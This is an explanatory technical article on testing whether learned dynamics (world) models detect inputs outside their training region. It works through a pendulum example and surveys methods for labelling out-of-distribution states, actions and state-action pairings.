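# Testing whether a learned model recognises when it is outside its training region

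## What the test asks of a model

A learned dynamics model is a program that predicts what will happen next when an agent takes a given action in a given situation. Engineers record a machine, a game or a simulation in operation, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its predictions match the recordings. Researchers also call such a program a world model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to an early control system described by Schmidhuber, in which the controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

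A learned model returns a prediction for any input of the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data, and often with the same confidence. Researchers can test for this by first sorting inputs into those the training data cover and those they do not. They then run the model on both groups and compare its stated uncertainty with its actual error.

### States, actions and the training region

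The *state* is a list of the facts about the system that matter for what it does next, and the *action* is what the agent does to the system. Given a state s and an action a, the model predicts the next state s′, either as a single value or as a probability distribution p(s′ | s, a). Robots with cameras rarely have access to the state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that these robots' models either predict the next observation directly or compress the history of observations and actions into an internal summary and predict how that summary changes.

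A motor-driven pendulum is simple enough to check by hand. A 1 kg weight sits at the end of a light rod 1 m long, and a motor at the pivot can twist the rod either way. The state has two numbers, the angle from hanging straight down and the angular velocity. The action is the motor's torque. Leaving out friction, the true motion follows

angular acceleration = torque − 9.81 × sin(angle)

with the torque in newton-metres and the acceleration in radians per second squared. The last term is gravity pulling the weight back towards the bottom. The pull is strongest when the rod is horizontal and vanishes when the weight stands upright at 180 degrees.

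Suppose the recordings contain thousands of pendulum swings, none of which went further than 60 degrees to either side. The *training region* is the set of state-action pairs the recordings cover. Before the test, the tester fixes a rule for deciding which pairs are inside the region (*in-distribution*) and which are outside it (*out-of-distribution*). Any pair with the pendulum at 150 degrees, most of the way to upright, is well outside.

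To make a longer forecast, called a *rollout*, the model predicts one step, uses that prediction as the next input, and repeats. Errors can therefore build up, and a rollout that starts inside the training region can leave it.

### Who acts on the predictions

A planner proposes many sequences of actions, runs each through the model, and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome. Robot controllers often repeat this in a scheme called model predictive control, where the robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) addresses the case where engineers have neither the true equations nor a simulator, so the learned model replaces both. A plan that reaches the goal in the model may then miss it on the real machine.

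Other agents learn in imagination, which means they practise on rollouts from the model instead of in the real world. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that an agent trained this way can keep the biases it learned from the model even if it never uses the model again after deployment. Their survey also covers models that evaluate other systems, for example by simulating how a candidate controller would behave. In that case, a wrong prediction leads to a wrong evaluation of the system being tested.

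### Noise and missing knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is random or because the model lacks information.

If the pendulum hangs next to an open window, gusts nudge the weight, and two swings that start alike end slightly differently. More recordings would not make the direction of the next gust predictable. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more experience does not reduce. With the window closed, the pendulum's motion at 150 degrees is still uncertain because the recordings stop at 60 and contain no measurement of gravity's pull at that height. An afternoon of higher swings would supply that measurement. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge and shrinks as experience accumulates.

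Only epistemic uncertainty can be expected to grow as the model leaves its training region. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) measured both kinds in image models. On unrelated test sets, the aleatoric estimate stayed roughly constant, while the epistemic estimate rose considerably. So an error bar learned purely from the scatter in the training data gives no warning outside the region, even if it is accurate inside.

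### A straight line at 150 degrees

The simplest model of the gravity term, a straight line through the origin, shows what goes wrong. Suppose we fit the line to sin(angle) by least squares, with angles spread evenly over the recorded range of plus or minus 60 degrees. The slope is about 0.895 per radian, and the typical error (root mean square) is about 0.027, on a quantity that reaches 0.87 at the edge of the range. The model does well within this range, and 0.027 is an accurate error bar there. The example has no noise, so all of the error comes from fitting a straight line to a gentle curve.

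Outside the range the same line and the same error bar give this:

| Angle | True sin(angle) | Straight line | Error | Error ÷ 0.027 error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° (inside) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 | about 1 |
| 60° (edge) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.07 | about 3 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.41 | about 15 |
| 120° | 0.87 | 1.87 | 1.01 | about 37 |
| 150° | 0.50 | 2.34 | 1.84 | more than 67 |

At 150 degrees the line gives a value that no sine can take. The model predicts that gravity pulls the weight back with a torque of about 23 newton-metres, when the actual torque is 4.9. A *confident extrapolation* is a wrong prediction outside the training region, given with low stated uncertainty.

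Neural networks do this too. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, trained networks to estimate the strength of gravity from simulated measurements of a pendulum's mass, rod length and largest angle, and ten timings of its swing. In training, gravity ranged from 5 to 15 m/s². When tested on values above 15, every network predicted something near the top of the training range and never higher, whereas the straight line overshoots. All three methods used to estimate uncertainty gave values far smaller than the errors. The result shows that the problem is not limited to straight lines, but because the networks were estimating a constant and not predicting motion, it does not show how often the problem affects modern world models.

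### Why ordinary training does not correct it

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard recipe for learning a model. An engineer runs the robot and records transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The engineer then chooses the model parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between the predicted and recorded next states. This sum, called the loss, has one term for each recorded transition and no others.

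The pendulum's loss thus has no term at 150 degrees. Two models that agree below 60 degrees and differ wildly above it get the same loss, so training cannot distinguish between them. A million more swings below 60 degrees would fix the slope more firmly at 0.895 but would not change this. The usual precaution of setting aside a random tenth of the recordings and checking the model on those doesn't help either. They come from the same swings, so the resulting error of 0.027 doesn't measure the model's accuracy above 60 degrees. Gammelli and colleagues therefore make sufficient data coverage of the state-action space a condition of the recipe.

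Large models have the same difficulty. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on video and recorded actions from 200 control tasks. Its rollouts could look fluent but be physically wrong, as when the ball in Pong teleported back into play after a point. They attribute such failures mainly to thin coverage of the state-action space. When they mapped failures against coverage on four tasks, the failures clustered where the data were sparse, especially at the edges of the region the training data covered.

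The model's stated confidence may not even be able to vary. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the part of DreamerV3, a widely used world model, that outputs probabilities for the next state. This part blends a fixed 1% of uniform probability into every prediction. By the paper's method of counting evidence, this amounts to assigning 198 units of evidence to every transition, including those the model was never trained on.

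### Why a planner makes it worse

A planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes. An outcome can look good because the action is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the search cannot distinguish the two. A small region where the model is wrong would do damage only occasionally if inputs arrived at random, but a planner can select actions from that region because of the model's errors.

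The straight-line pendulum shows the effect. Suppose a planner must find the fastest swing through the bottom, with the motor off afterwards, that still turns back by 150 degrees, where the weight would hit a cable. On the real pendulum, the answer is about 6.05 radians per second. The model overstates gravity's pull at high angles, so it predicts that a weight passing the bottom at 7.76 will turn back in time, and the planner selects a speed close to that. On the real pendulum, any speed above about 6.26 carries the weight over the top. For swings that turn back at 60 degrees, the model agrees with the real pendulum to within about one per cent (3.10 in the model, 3.13 in reality), so an engineer who checked only familiar swings would not notice the error.

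Gradient-based planners, which adjust each action in whatever direction improves the predicted result, have the same weakness. According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), they often propose action sequences outside the training distribution, which take the model into regions with little or no training data.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures this in released world models. The planners it studies sample many candidate plans and refine them over several rounds. Of the problems solved by the plan from at least one round, the paper reports the share where further search ended in a plan that fails. In one set of comparisons, the shares were 52%, 16% and 7%. Limiting the size of the actions, known as clipping, brought them to 37%, 16% and 1%, so oversized actions explain only part of the failures. The spread between the figures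 is also a reason not to assume that any one of them applies to another model.

One remedy for the exploitation of model errors is to keep the planner's search close to the training data. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves that, on the candidates a planner tries first, the model's error is at most its error on the training actions plus a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the two sets of actions. The guarantee covers a single prediction step, and it no longer applies directly once the planner starts refining its candidates, which is when exploitation sets in. *Back on Track* (2026) starts a robot's search from the action its existing controller would have taken, and claims only that this reduces exploitation. The planner still needs a way to detect when it has left the region where the model is accurate.

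### Acceptable responses, and the failure

Outside the training region a model can do three things that a user can live with.

- **Predict correctly.** Had the engineer fitted a multiple of sin(angle) in place of a straight line, the same recordings would have given the right answer at 150 degrees. Being out-of-distribution does not make a prediction wrong, and a test that punished all confidence outside the region would fail a good model.
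- **Report doubt.** The prediction may be poor so long as the stated uncertainty is large enough to match. An error bar that grew from 0.027 to 0.1 at 150 degrees would have moved in the right direction and would still be 18 times too small.
- **Decline.** The system gives no prediction and hands over to something else, such as a cautious fallback controller.

The failure is confident extrapolation, wrong and sure of it.

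Treating a model's predictions as uncertain outside its training region has different consequences from never going there. Some planners keep a robot inside a "trusted domain" where the model is accurate. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) argues that data are often too scarce for this and that robots have to leave the domain temporarily anyway. Its planner updates its error bounds as new data come in and behaves more cautiously in unfamiliar areas, for instance by keeping the robot further from obstacles. This works only if the bounds are about the right size, so the test has to measure how much uncertainty the model reports as well as whether it reports any.

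### The grid

An input has two parts, a state and an action, and either can be unfamiliar. A test therefore crosses regions of starting states with regions of actions:

| | Torques like those in the recordings | Torques of a kind absent from the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| **Start within the recorded swings** | Familiar state, familiar action | Unseen action |
| **Start at an angle kept out of training** | Held-out starting state | Both unfamiliar at once |

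A *held-out starting state* is a state where test predictions begin and whose surroundings the tester kept out of the training data. An *unseen action* is an action, or sequence of actions, of a kind that is not in the training data.

The top left corner needs to be split, because a familiar state and a familiar action may never have occurred together in training. Suppose the recordings include angles near 50 degrees and hard pushes from the motor, but the motor only pushed hard near the bottom. A hard push at 50 degrees is then an *unseen pairing*. Wen and colleagues single out this case because the model can still make a sharp prediction there, even though no observed transition supports it. Checking only the state or only the action would miss the unseen pairing.

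The rest of that corner is the baseline, where the model should be accurate and report low uncertainty. Without this baseline, a model that reported high uncertainty everywhere would get full marks despite being useless to a planner.

Each combination is a *test cell* and gets its own score, because pooling the cells hides the failure. If one test case in a hundred starts at 150 degrees and the rest lie within the recorded swings, the straight line's median error is almost the same as it would be without that case.

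## Declaring which starting states are in-distribution

The rows of the pendulum grid separate starts within the recorded swings from starts kept out of training, so the tester needs a rule for where the recorded swings end. There are four common ways to set this boundary: withholding a range of states before training; labelling test states afterwards by their distance to the training data; withholding whole scenes, objects or tasks; and selecting the states where the model's estimated uncertainty is high. Each supports a different conclusion, and the last can make the test worthless.

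### Withholding a range of states

The tester picks a variable and divides its range before training. For the pendulum, the model trains on angles up to 60 degrees to either side, angles from 60 to 80 degrees stay unused, and test predictions start between 80 and 150 degrees.

The unused strip is a *buffer*. Without it, the two groups would meet at 60 degrees, where they hardly differ. The straight-line model of gravity is off by 0.07 at 60 degrees and by 0.08 at 61, so reporting the same uncertainty for both would be reasonable, yet the test would count it as a miss. At 80 degrees the line is off by 0.26, about ten times its error bar, so unchanged confidence there is a real fault. The tester can still run the model inside the buffer to see how the error grows, as long as those results count towards neither group.

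Published tests differ in how they separate the test range from the training range. In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), balls in parabolic flight start at speeds of 1 to 4 in training and 4.5 to 6 in the test, which leaves a gap, but their radii run from 0.7 to 1.5 in training and from 1.5 to 2 in the test, with no gap. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) also leaves no gap, training on ramps of 15 to 45 degrees and testing on ramps of 45 to 60. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) trains on speeds of 1 to 4 and tests beyond both ends of that range, down to 0.05 and up to 6. Slow starts are easy to forget, but they are also missing from the training data.

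The same laws of motion should apply to in-distribution and out-of-distribution starting states, as they do in *Learning How the World Evolves*. *What about gravity in video generation?* optionally changes the friction by up to 25% in its out-of-distribution set. When the friction is changed, a failure could come from either that change or the unfamiliar start, and the tester could not tell which from the score alone.

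The tester chooses a range cut before the model exists, so nothing about the model can influence it. The tester also knows exactly what is missing from the data and can plot error against distance from the cut. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used a simulator of moving and colliding objects to test video models inside the training distribution, outside it, and on new combinations. The 2025 version of the paper reports perfect generalisation inside the training distribution and failure outside it, where the models tended to copy the closest training example.

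Holding out part of the training data means training the model again on what remains. This may be too expensive for a large model, and the retrained copy differs slightly from the model that people will use. The tester must also be able to read the variable that determines which data are held out. *SmallWorlds* (2025), a benchmark built for this sort of analysis, gives access to the full physical state because images omit information that affects the next step, such as velocities and objects out of view.

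### Applying the cut to every visited state

Starting every training run at 60 degrees or less does not enforce the cut, because runs can move past 60 degrees after they start.

Suppose a training run begins at rest at 60 degrees and the motor always pushes in the direction the weight is moving, with a torque of 1 newton-metre, about a tenth of gravity's maximum torque. The weight reaches about 75 degrees on the other side on its first swing and about 92 degrees on the swing back, so the training data includes states from the region that was meant to be withheld. If the model then predicts well at 90 degrees with low uncertainty, the tester will wrongly conclude that it has generalised.

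So the tester has to check every state in every recording. If the model trains on sequences, the tester has to drop each sequence that contains a withheld state, whether in the history the model receives or in the outcome it learns to predict.

Angle alone is also too narrow a criterion. A weight released at 150 degrees falls back through 60 at about 5.2 radians per second. If the recorded swings all turned back by 60 degrees, they contain that angle only at speeds near zero, so the falling weight's state is outside the recorded data. A better label for this pendulum is the angle at which it would turn back with the motor off, which depends on both position and speed. By this label, a weight passing the bottom at 6.05 radians per second counts as a 150-degree state, and the tester withholds it with the others.

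In an early example, *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, Radic Webster and Flach (2021) applied the cut to the transitions themselves. They recorded random behaviour in cartpole, a simulation of a cart balancing a pole. They then removed every transition in which the pole leaned past 6 degrees to one side and trained an ensemble of networks on the rest. The networks disagreed more in the removed region than in the region they were trained on. A planner that penalised this disagreement spent less time in the removed region and collected less reward. The cut had no buffer. The study also mapped the uncertainty without comparing it with the model's prediction error in the removed region, so it does not show whether the uncertainty rose enough there.

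Even a correct label describes only a prediction's starting state. *Biased Dreams* examines rollouts whose predicted states drift back towards familiar ones.

### Starts that lead somewhere the data never went

Some systems have a natural boundary that can't be seen in any single variable. With a little friction and a constant torque of 5 newton-metres, the pendulum can either come to rest at about 31 degrees or keep spinning over the top, as the motor replaces the energy lost to friction on each turn. Each long-run behaviour is an *attractor*, and the set of starting states that lead to it is its *basin of attraction*.

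In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) propose dividing starting states by basin of attraction. They train on runs from some basins and test on starts in a basin the training data never entered. Two starts on either side of a basin boundary can be almost identical and still end differently, so a rule based on closeness would put both in the same group.

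For flexible black-box models, good performance in the observed basins provably does not guarantee good performance in the others. Infinitely many models reproduce the observed basins perfectly but have an error above some fixed amount elsewhere. In experiments on the Duffing oscillator, a standard system with two resting points, three common types of model, each trained 50 times on runs from one basin, failed to reproduce the other. More data from the first basin did not help.

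In another experiment, Göring and colleagues took models that already reproduced both basins and continued training them on data from only one. Error in the omitted basin rose about 20-fold, while error in the other stayed about the same. The increase is hard to attribute to a lack of capacity, since the same models had previously reproduced both basins. A model can therefore lose a region it once covered, which is a reason to define the training region by the data used at the end of training.

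One exception was a method that builds equations from a supplied list of terms. It generalised to the unobserved basin when the list contained the right terms, much as a fitted sine would have been right at 150 degrees. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, still describe prediction beyond the observed regimes as essentially unresolved, but they report that modified models made accurate predictions in new regimes.

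Labelling starting states by basin has practical limits. The tester needs to know where the basins are, which usually takes a simulator. Basins also describe where a system settles in the long run, so a model may predict the next tenth of a second correctly on both sides of a boundary.

### Labelling states by distance to the training data

When retraining is out of the question, the tester can leave the training data alone and ask how far each test state lies from them. Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026), in *ATLAS*, give a complete recipe. Their paper is about a training method for world models that plan in a *latent* space, meaning a compressed internal summary of the camera image. To compare models on familiar and unfamiliar episodes, they label the episodes as follows:

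1. Draw a bank of 50,000 states from the training data.
2. Standardise each coordinate, by subtracting its mean in the bank and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. For each state along an episode's demonstrated path, from the start to the goal, take the mean distance to the 50 nearest states in the bank.
4. Average these distances over the path, which gives one number per episode.
5. Split the 200 episodes at the median. The 100 with the larger distances count as out-of-distribution and the other 100 as in-distribution.

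Standardising stops the coordinate with the largest numbers from dominating. If the pendulum's recorded angles spread evenly over plus or minus 60 degrees, their standard deviation is about 35 degrees, so a state at 150 degrees lies about 2.6 standard deviations beyond the edge. However, the position of an object that nothing will touch still counts as much as the position of the one about to be pushed. Angles also need care, because 179 and −179 degrees differ numerically by 358 but are only 2 degrees apart on the pendulum.

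The labels are based on the simulator's true state and don't depend on any model, so the same labels apply to every model in the comparison. Fang and colleagues repeated the procedure for three tasks and five random draws of episodes.

The weak point is the median split, which labels half the cases out-of-distribution wherever they lie. It would label 100 of the 200 pendulum starts out-of-distribution even if all of them lay below 60 degrees, and 100 of them familiar even if all lay between 80 and 150 degrees. The split can show whether performance falls as distance grows, but it cannot establish whether any cases lie outside the training region, or how many do. The threshold also changes with each sample of episodes, so the same episode could fall on different sides in two draws.

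*ATLAS* draws its evaluation episodes from the full set of demonstrations rather than a held-out part. The model may therefore have trained on a path labelled "out", so the label is better read as "sparsely covered".

A fixed threshold avoids much of the trouble. The tester sets aside some training recordings at random, measures their distances to the rest, and sets the threshold at a high percentile of those distances, for example the 99th. A test state beyond the threshold is further from the training data than nearly all of the held-out recordings were. The share of test states labelled "out" can then be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on where those states lie.

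### What the distance predicted

The split tracked difficulty more closely on TwoRoom than on PushT. In TwoRoom, an agent has to find its way through an opening between two rooms. LeWM, the existing world model that ATLAS modifies, reached the goal in 74.8% of the nearer episodes and 41.2% of the farther ones. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. LeWM's success rates there were 48.2% and 42.0%, with a standard deviation of about five points between draws.

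Fang and colleagues then tested whether the distance could still be detected inside the model. They measured it at several stages, from the features in the image encoder to the final latent that the planner uses, each time against a separate bank of 1,500 training frames. They used AUROC to measure how well the distance separated failed plans from successful ones across 200 episodes. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a larger distance than a randomly chosen successful one, with 0.5 being chance.

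| Task | Encoder features (LeWM) | Planning latent (LeWM) | True state (LeWM) | Planning latent (ATLAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| TwoRoom | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| OGBench-Cube (robot arm) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

On PushT, distance from the data predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.76 in the encoder features and 0.44 in the planning latent. With 200 episodes, an AUROC varies by roughly 0.04 in either direction by chance, so 0.44 is hardly distinguishable from the 0.5 expected of random guessing. The encoder features contained information about how unusual a state was, but most of it was missing from the latent in which the planner compared outcomes. ATLAS adds a training term that copies the pattern of distances between states from the encoder into the latent, which raised the latent's AUROC to 0.75.

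Where possible, a tester should measure the distance between a starting state and the training states using physical state variables, not the model's latent space. A model may encode an unfamiliar state close to familiar ones, and latent distance would then wrongly label that state in-distribution. The labels would be wrong for the models that most need testing, those that can't tell unfamiliar states from familiar ones.

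The figures don't establish that a large distance gives advance warning of failure, because the distance comes from the last three steps of each episode. An agent that has already gone wrong by then may have reached an unusual state, in which case the large distance is partly a result of the failure. Failure here also means missing the goal, which can have causes other than a wrong prediction.

### Withholding scenes, objects or tasks

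A tester can hold out whole tasks, scenes or versions of an environment, rather than just a range of states, to imitate changes such as moving a robot from one kitchen to another. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) does this in eight simulated environments for video models that take actions as input. The models train only on the in-distribution versions. Some test versions have, for example, a different number of cubes to push, a longer or shorter rope, a different size of cloth or more sand. Others move the goals, as when a robot arm has to work in a larger area. The MMBench2 benchmark also holds out tasks, and the tests of C3, a method for video models that report their uncertainty, use changes of scene.

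Such a split resembles what happens in use, and it needs no measure of distance, which would be hard to define between a scene with two cubes and one with five. But the tester learns less about the cause of a failure, because a new kitchen changes the lighting, the objects and the layout together. The tester also cannot say how far the new scene is from the training region, so two benchmarks of this type are hard to compare.

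Withheld episodes can also consist mostly of familiar states. *LeFlow* (2026) trains a planner on 80% of episodes and tests it on the rest. Success was statistically indistinguishable from the in-distribution result on every benchmark, including 100% on TwoRoom. The paper calls the split strict because it withholds entire interaction sequences. This prevents overlap between neighbouring clips of one episode, but another walk through the same two rooms passes through much the same places, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar states. The split also applied only to the planner, while the underlying world model stayed frozen.

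Measuring distance provides a quick check on this approach. The withheld episodes are just an ordinary test set if they are no further from the training data than randomly chosen training episodes are from each other.

### Selecting states by the model's own uncertainty

A seemingly efficient way to find a model's weak spots is to run it on many states, label those where its own uncertainty is highest as out-of-distribution, and test it on them.

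A test of an uncertainty score cannot fail if the tester used the same score to label the states. Suppose the tester ranks 200 states by ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several models trained on the same task, and labels the top 100 "out" and the rest "in". Every "out" state then has a higher score than every "in" state, so the AUROC is exactly 1. Random numbers would also give an AUROC of 1 if they replaced the disagreement in both the labelling and the test.

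The labels also hide the failure that the test is meant to find. When the model extrapolates confidently, its stated uncertainty is low, so the starting state is labelled "in-distribution" and any error looks like an ordinary one made inside the training region.

Weaker forms of the problem are easier to overlook. If two ensembles have the same design and training recordings, the members of each will tend to disagree on the same states, so labels from one ensemble will overstate how well the other detects unfamiliar states. Distance labels likewise favour uncertainty scores based on distance to the training data. Fang and colleagues avoid this in their diagnostic by comparing distance with planning failure, which is determined independently in the simulator.

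Selecting states by the model's uncertainty is appropriate for deciding where to record more data. For a test, the in-distribution label has to come instead from the data, the physics or the design of the scenes.

### Choosing states the system can be in

To measure a prediction's error, the tester needs a true outcome to compare it with, so they must be able to put the system into the held-out state, or catch it there, and record what happens next. The motor can pump the pendulum up to 150 degrees, so that region qualifies. A simulator will often accept a state in which two solid objects overlap and then throw them apart, but the tester can't conclude anything useful from a model's failure to predict this.

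Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by which behaviour would reach them. *On-policy* states are those an agent visits when it follows its learned behaviour. *Off-policy* states are those that some other behaviour would reach. *Unreachable* states are those that no behaviour reaches from the fixed starting point. They are still valid states, because the environment's rules define what follows from them, and a tester who controls the simulator can set them up directly. In the video game Amidar, where the player fills in line segments on a grid, Witty and colleagues started a trained agent with one segment already filled. Its reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though it started closer to finishing the level than usual.

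Distorted images are a poor substitute for valid but unfamiliar states, because a score that detects noise on the screen may still miss a new level of a game. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), Bykovets, Metz and colleagues note that earlier work on Atari games produced out-of-distribution inputs by adding noise or blur to the screen. They instead used valid game states from recordings of people playing levels that their agents had not reached. They did add noise to the inputs in a separate search over training settings, because it was fast, but found that it seemed to produce more obvious out-of-distribution cases.

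### Familiarity depends on how the model was trained

The list of recordings is not always a good guide to what the model knows at the end of training. Bykovets and colleagues distinguish three situations for agents that learn by trial and error:

- In offline training the agent goes over one fixed batch of recordings repeatedly, so the whole batch counts as in-distribution, including the poor attempts.
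- In off-policy training it learns from a large store of current and past experience, so older states remain familiar as long as they stay in the store.
- In on-policy training it learns only from its most recent behaviour. States it saw early on and no longer visits can become unfamiliar again, because later updates overwrite what it learned there.

These definitions concern the networks that choose actions and estimate future reward. They also apply to a dynamics model whose training data change during training, and the unlearning that Göring and colleagues measured suggests that such a model can forget states it had learned. For such a model, the tester should save the contents of the store at the end of training and use them to decide which starting states are in-distribution. A tester who used an old log would label some states as in-distribution that the model has since forgotten.

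If a model was trained earlier on other data, it may be familiar with scenes that are absent from the task recordings. *Vid2World* (2025) turns a video generator trained on internet footage into a world model by training it further on recordings with actions. The footage covers far more objects and layouts than the task recordings do, and the paper argues that the model keeps broadly useful physical knowledge from it.

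In the ATLAS comparison, DINO-WM, a world model whose image encoder was trained on roughly 142 million outside images, succeeded in 97.8% of the nearer TwoRoom episodes and 98.2% of the farther ones. The episodes were labelled by their distance from the task data, and the half labelled "out" was no harder for this model. With pretrained models, a tester can safely claim only that a state lies outside the data used in the final stage of training.

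### When the training data are undisclosed

Many developers do not publish what their models trained on, so an outside tester cannot withhold data from training or measure how far a test state is from the training data. Witty and colleagues warned that a trained agent may have visited supposedly new states during training without the tester's knowledge. They avoid this problem by using unreachable states, which the agent cannot have met in the training environment because no behaviour there could have led to them. This method requires access to the training environment but not to the training episodes. It fails if the developer may have used other environments or altered starting points.

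For general video models, where the starting state is the first frame, the tester can build new scenes with known physics. *Motion Without State* (2026) tests nine models on a coloured ball moving over a dark board, with a fixed camera and corner markers that give the scale. The geometry, physical law and initial state are known, and running a simulator's output through the same tracking software shows how much error the measurement adds. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) starts eight models from newly generated images in 40 tasks and checks the resulting 1,280 videos against physical criteria. The best model scored 57.76 out of 100.

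A new image can still show a familiar situation, such as a ball rolling down a slope, which is common in any large collection of videos. A test that relies on new images can therefore show that a model's prediction was wrong and, if the model reports uncertainty, that its confidence was high. It cannot show that unfamiliarity caused the error, because the test has no set of states known to be familiar for comparison.

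A partial solution is to test a graded series of states, such as the same ball on slopes from ordinary to extreme, and check whether error and stated uncertainty rise together. A better solution is for the tester to send the test states to the developer, who computes their distances to the training set by an agreed procedure and returns only the distances, without sharing the data. The tester has to trust that the developer used the full training set, and should fix the threshold before seeing the distances.

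## Declaring which actions are unseen, alone or in combination with a state

Training data can include many examples of a state but none of a particular action taken there. Suppose the recordings contain ten thousand moments with the weight near the bottom, and the motor never pushed harder than 1 newton-metre (N·m) in any of them. A rule based on states alone correctly labels every start near the bottom as in-distribution, but it does not flag a test where the model must predict the effect of a 2 N·m push. The tester therefore also needs a rule for actions and another for combinations of states and actions.

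### Four ways an action can be new

The simplest case is a *value outside the trained range*. The pendulum model trains on torques up to 1 N·m in either direction, the tester leaves 1 to 1.5 as a buffer, and the test uses 1.5 to 2. The true equation adds the torque, so a model with a linear torque term would still be right at 2. A neural network's output may level off instead, as Caldeira and Nord's networks did for gravity. If it predicts the same acceleration for a torque of 2 as for a torque of 1, the acceleration is wrong by 1 radian per second squared. After a tenth of a second, the angle is off by only 0.3 degrees, so the tester has to run the prediction long enough for the action to matter.

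A *new type of action* has an effect that no recorded action had, such as a brake that clamps the pivot. A model whose only action input is a torque cannot receive this command, so the test makes sense only for models with a more general interface, such as one that reads an action from a video clip. *ShadowDancer* (2026) describes such a model for video games. After training, its developers used game modifications to add a new character and a two-handed sword that swings, where the earlier weapons fired shots. They recorded the new movements on one map and replayed the extracted actions on others, and the generated video reproduced both the character's gait and the swing. This is easier than predicting the result of an action nobody has demonstrated, because the clip had already shown the model what the motion looks like.

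A *new sequence of familiar actions* is an unfamiliar input for models that receive several past steps, or a block of actions, as a single input, as many image-based models do. If a model instead receives the full state and one action at a time, the order of the actions affects it only through the states they lead to. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) shows a robot video model following action sequences that were absent from its fine-tuning data, and attributes this to the model's earlier training on simulated robot tasks. *UniAction* (2026) trains on samples that each contain one form of action, such as a force, a camera movement or a hand pose, and then combines the forms both at once and in sequence. In both cases the evidence is a few example videos.

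The last kind is a familiar state paired with a familiar action when the two never occur together in training. A single action with several parts can also be unseen in this way, if each part is familiar but the combination is new. In *H3-World* (2026), a command to a game world combines a character movement with a camera movement, and 83 of the 135 valid combinations occur in training. The model followed both parts of one unseen combination, but that is little evidence of how it would handle the other 51.

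### Marginal and joint coverage

To create an unseen pairing for the pendulum, the tester removes every transition with an angle above 30 degrees and a torque above 0.5 N·m, in either direction. Angles between 30 and 60 degrees remain in the data with lower torques, and higher torques remain with smaller angles. Each value still has *marginal coverage*, meaning that it occurs somewhere in the training data, but the removed combinations lack *joint coverage* because their parts never occur together. On a chart of angle against torque, the missing corner is a quarter of the area, but separate histograms of angle and torque would show no gap.

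In real recordings, some pairings of action and scene are usually rare and others are missing entirely. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by estimating how often the recorded behaviour chose each action in each scene. It counts an action as poorly supported when its estimated share falls below 1/(B × M), where B is the number of candidate actions and M is a limit set in advance. With ten candidate torques and M equal to 5, the threshold is 2%. Giving the few existing examples more weight in training can improve the model on a rare pairing, but not on an absent one, which has no examples to weight. A tester should therefore report rare and absent pairings separately.

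In simulated table-top pushing, Kim and colleagues combined this measure of support with an estimate of the model's error to decide which of a planner's choices to trust. The trusted choices fell short of the best available action by 0.06 on average, and the rest by 0.38. But the shares are estimates from a fitted model, so they are least reliable in scenes that are rare in the recordings.

### The five test cells

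With the pairing cut, the pendulum test has five cells. For each cell, the last column shows what it likely means if the model is confidently wrong there and passes in the others.

| Test cell | Starting angle | Torque | What failure here alone would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | Up to 60° | Up to 1 N·m, without the removed corner | The model or its error bar is wrong even where data exist, so the other cells are hard to interpret |
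| New start | 80° to 150° | Up to 0.5 N·m | The model gets gravity wrong at high angles, and its uncertainty does not respond to an unfamiliar state |
| New action | Up to 30° | 1.5 to 2 N·m | The model gets strong pushes wrong, and its uncertainty does not respond to the action, perhaps because it depends on the state alone |
| Both new | 80° to 150° | 1.5 to 2 N·m | Uncertainty rises enough for either change, but not for the larger error when both occur |
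| Unseen pairing | 40° to 60° | 0.7 to 1 N·m | The model or its uncertainty treats state and action separately, and each looks familiar |

The limits in the second and third columns keep the cells from overlapping. A start at 100 degrees with a torque of 0.8 would be both a new state and a hard push at a high angle, a combination the pairing cut also removed, so the "new start" cell uses only gentle torques. The last row leaves a buffer around the removed corner for the same reason as before.

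A case can still move from one cell to another during a rollout. Under a constant push of 2 N·m, a weight released at 60 degrees on one side swings to about 92 degrees on the other, where the state is new as well as the action. The same push lifts a weight hanging at rest to only about 24 degrees, so a tester who starts there can follow the new action for a full swing without leaving the familiar angles.

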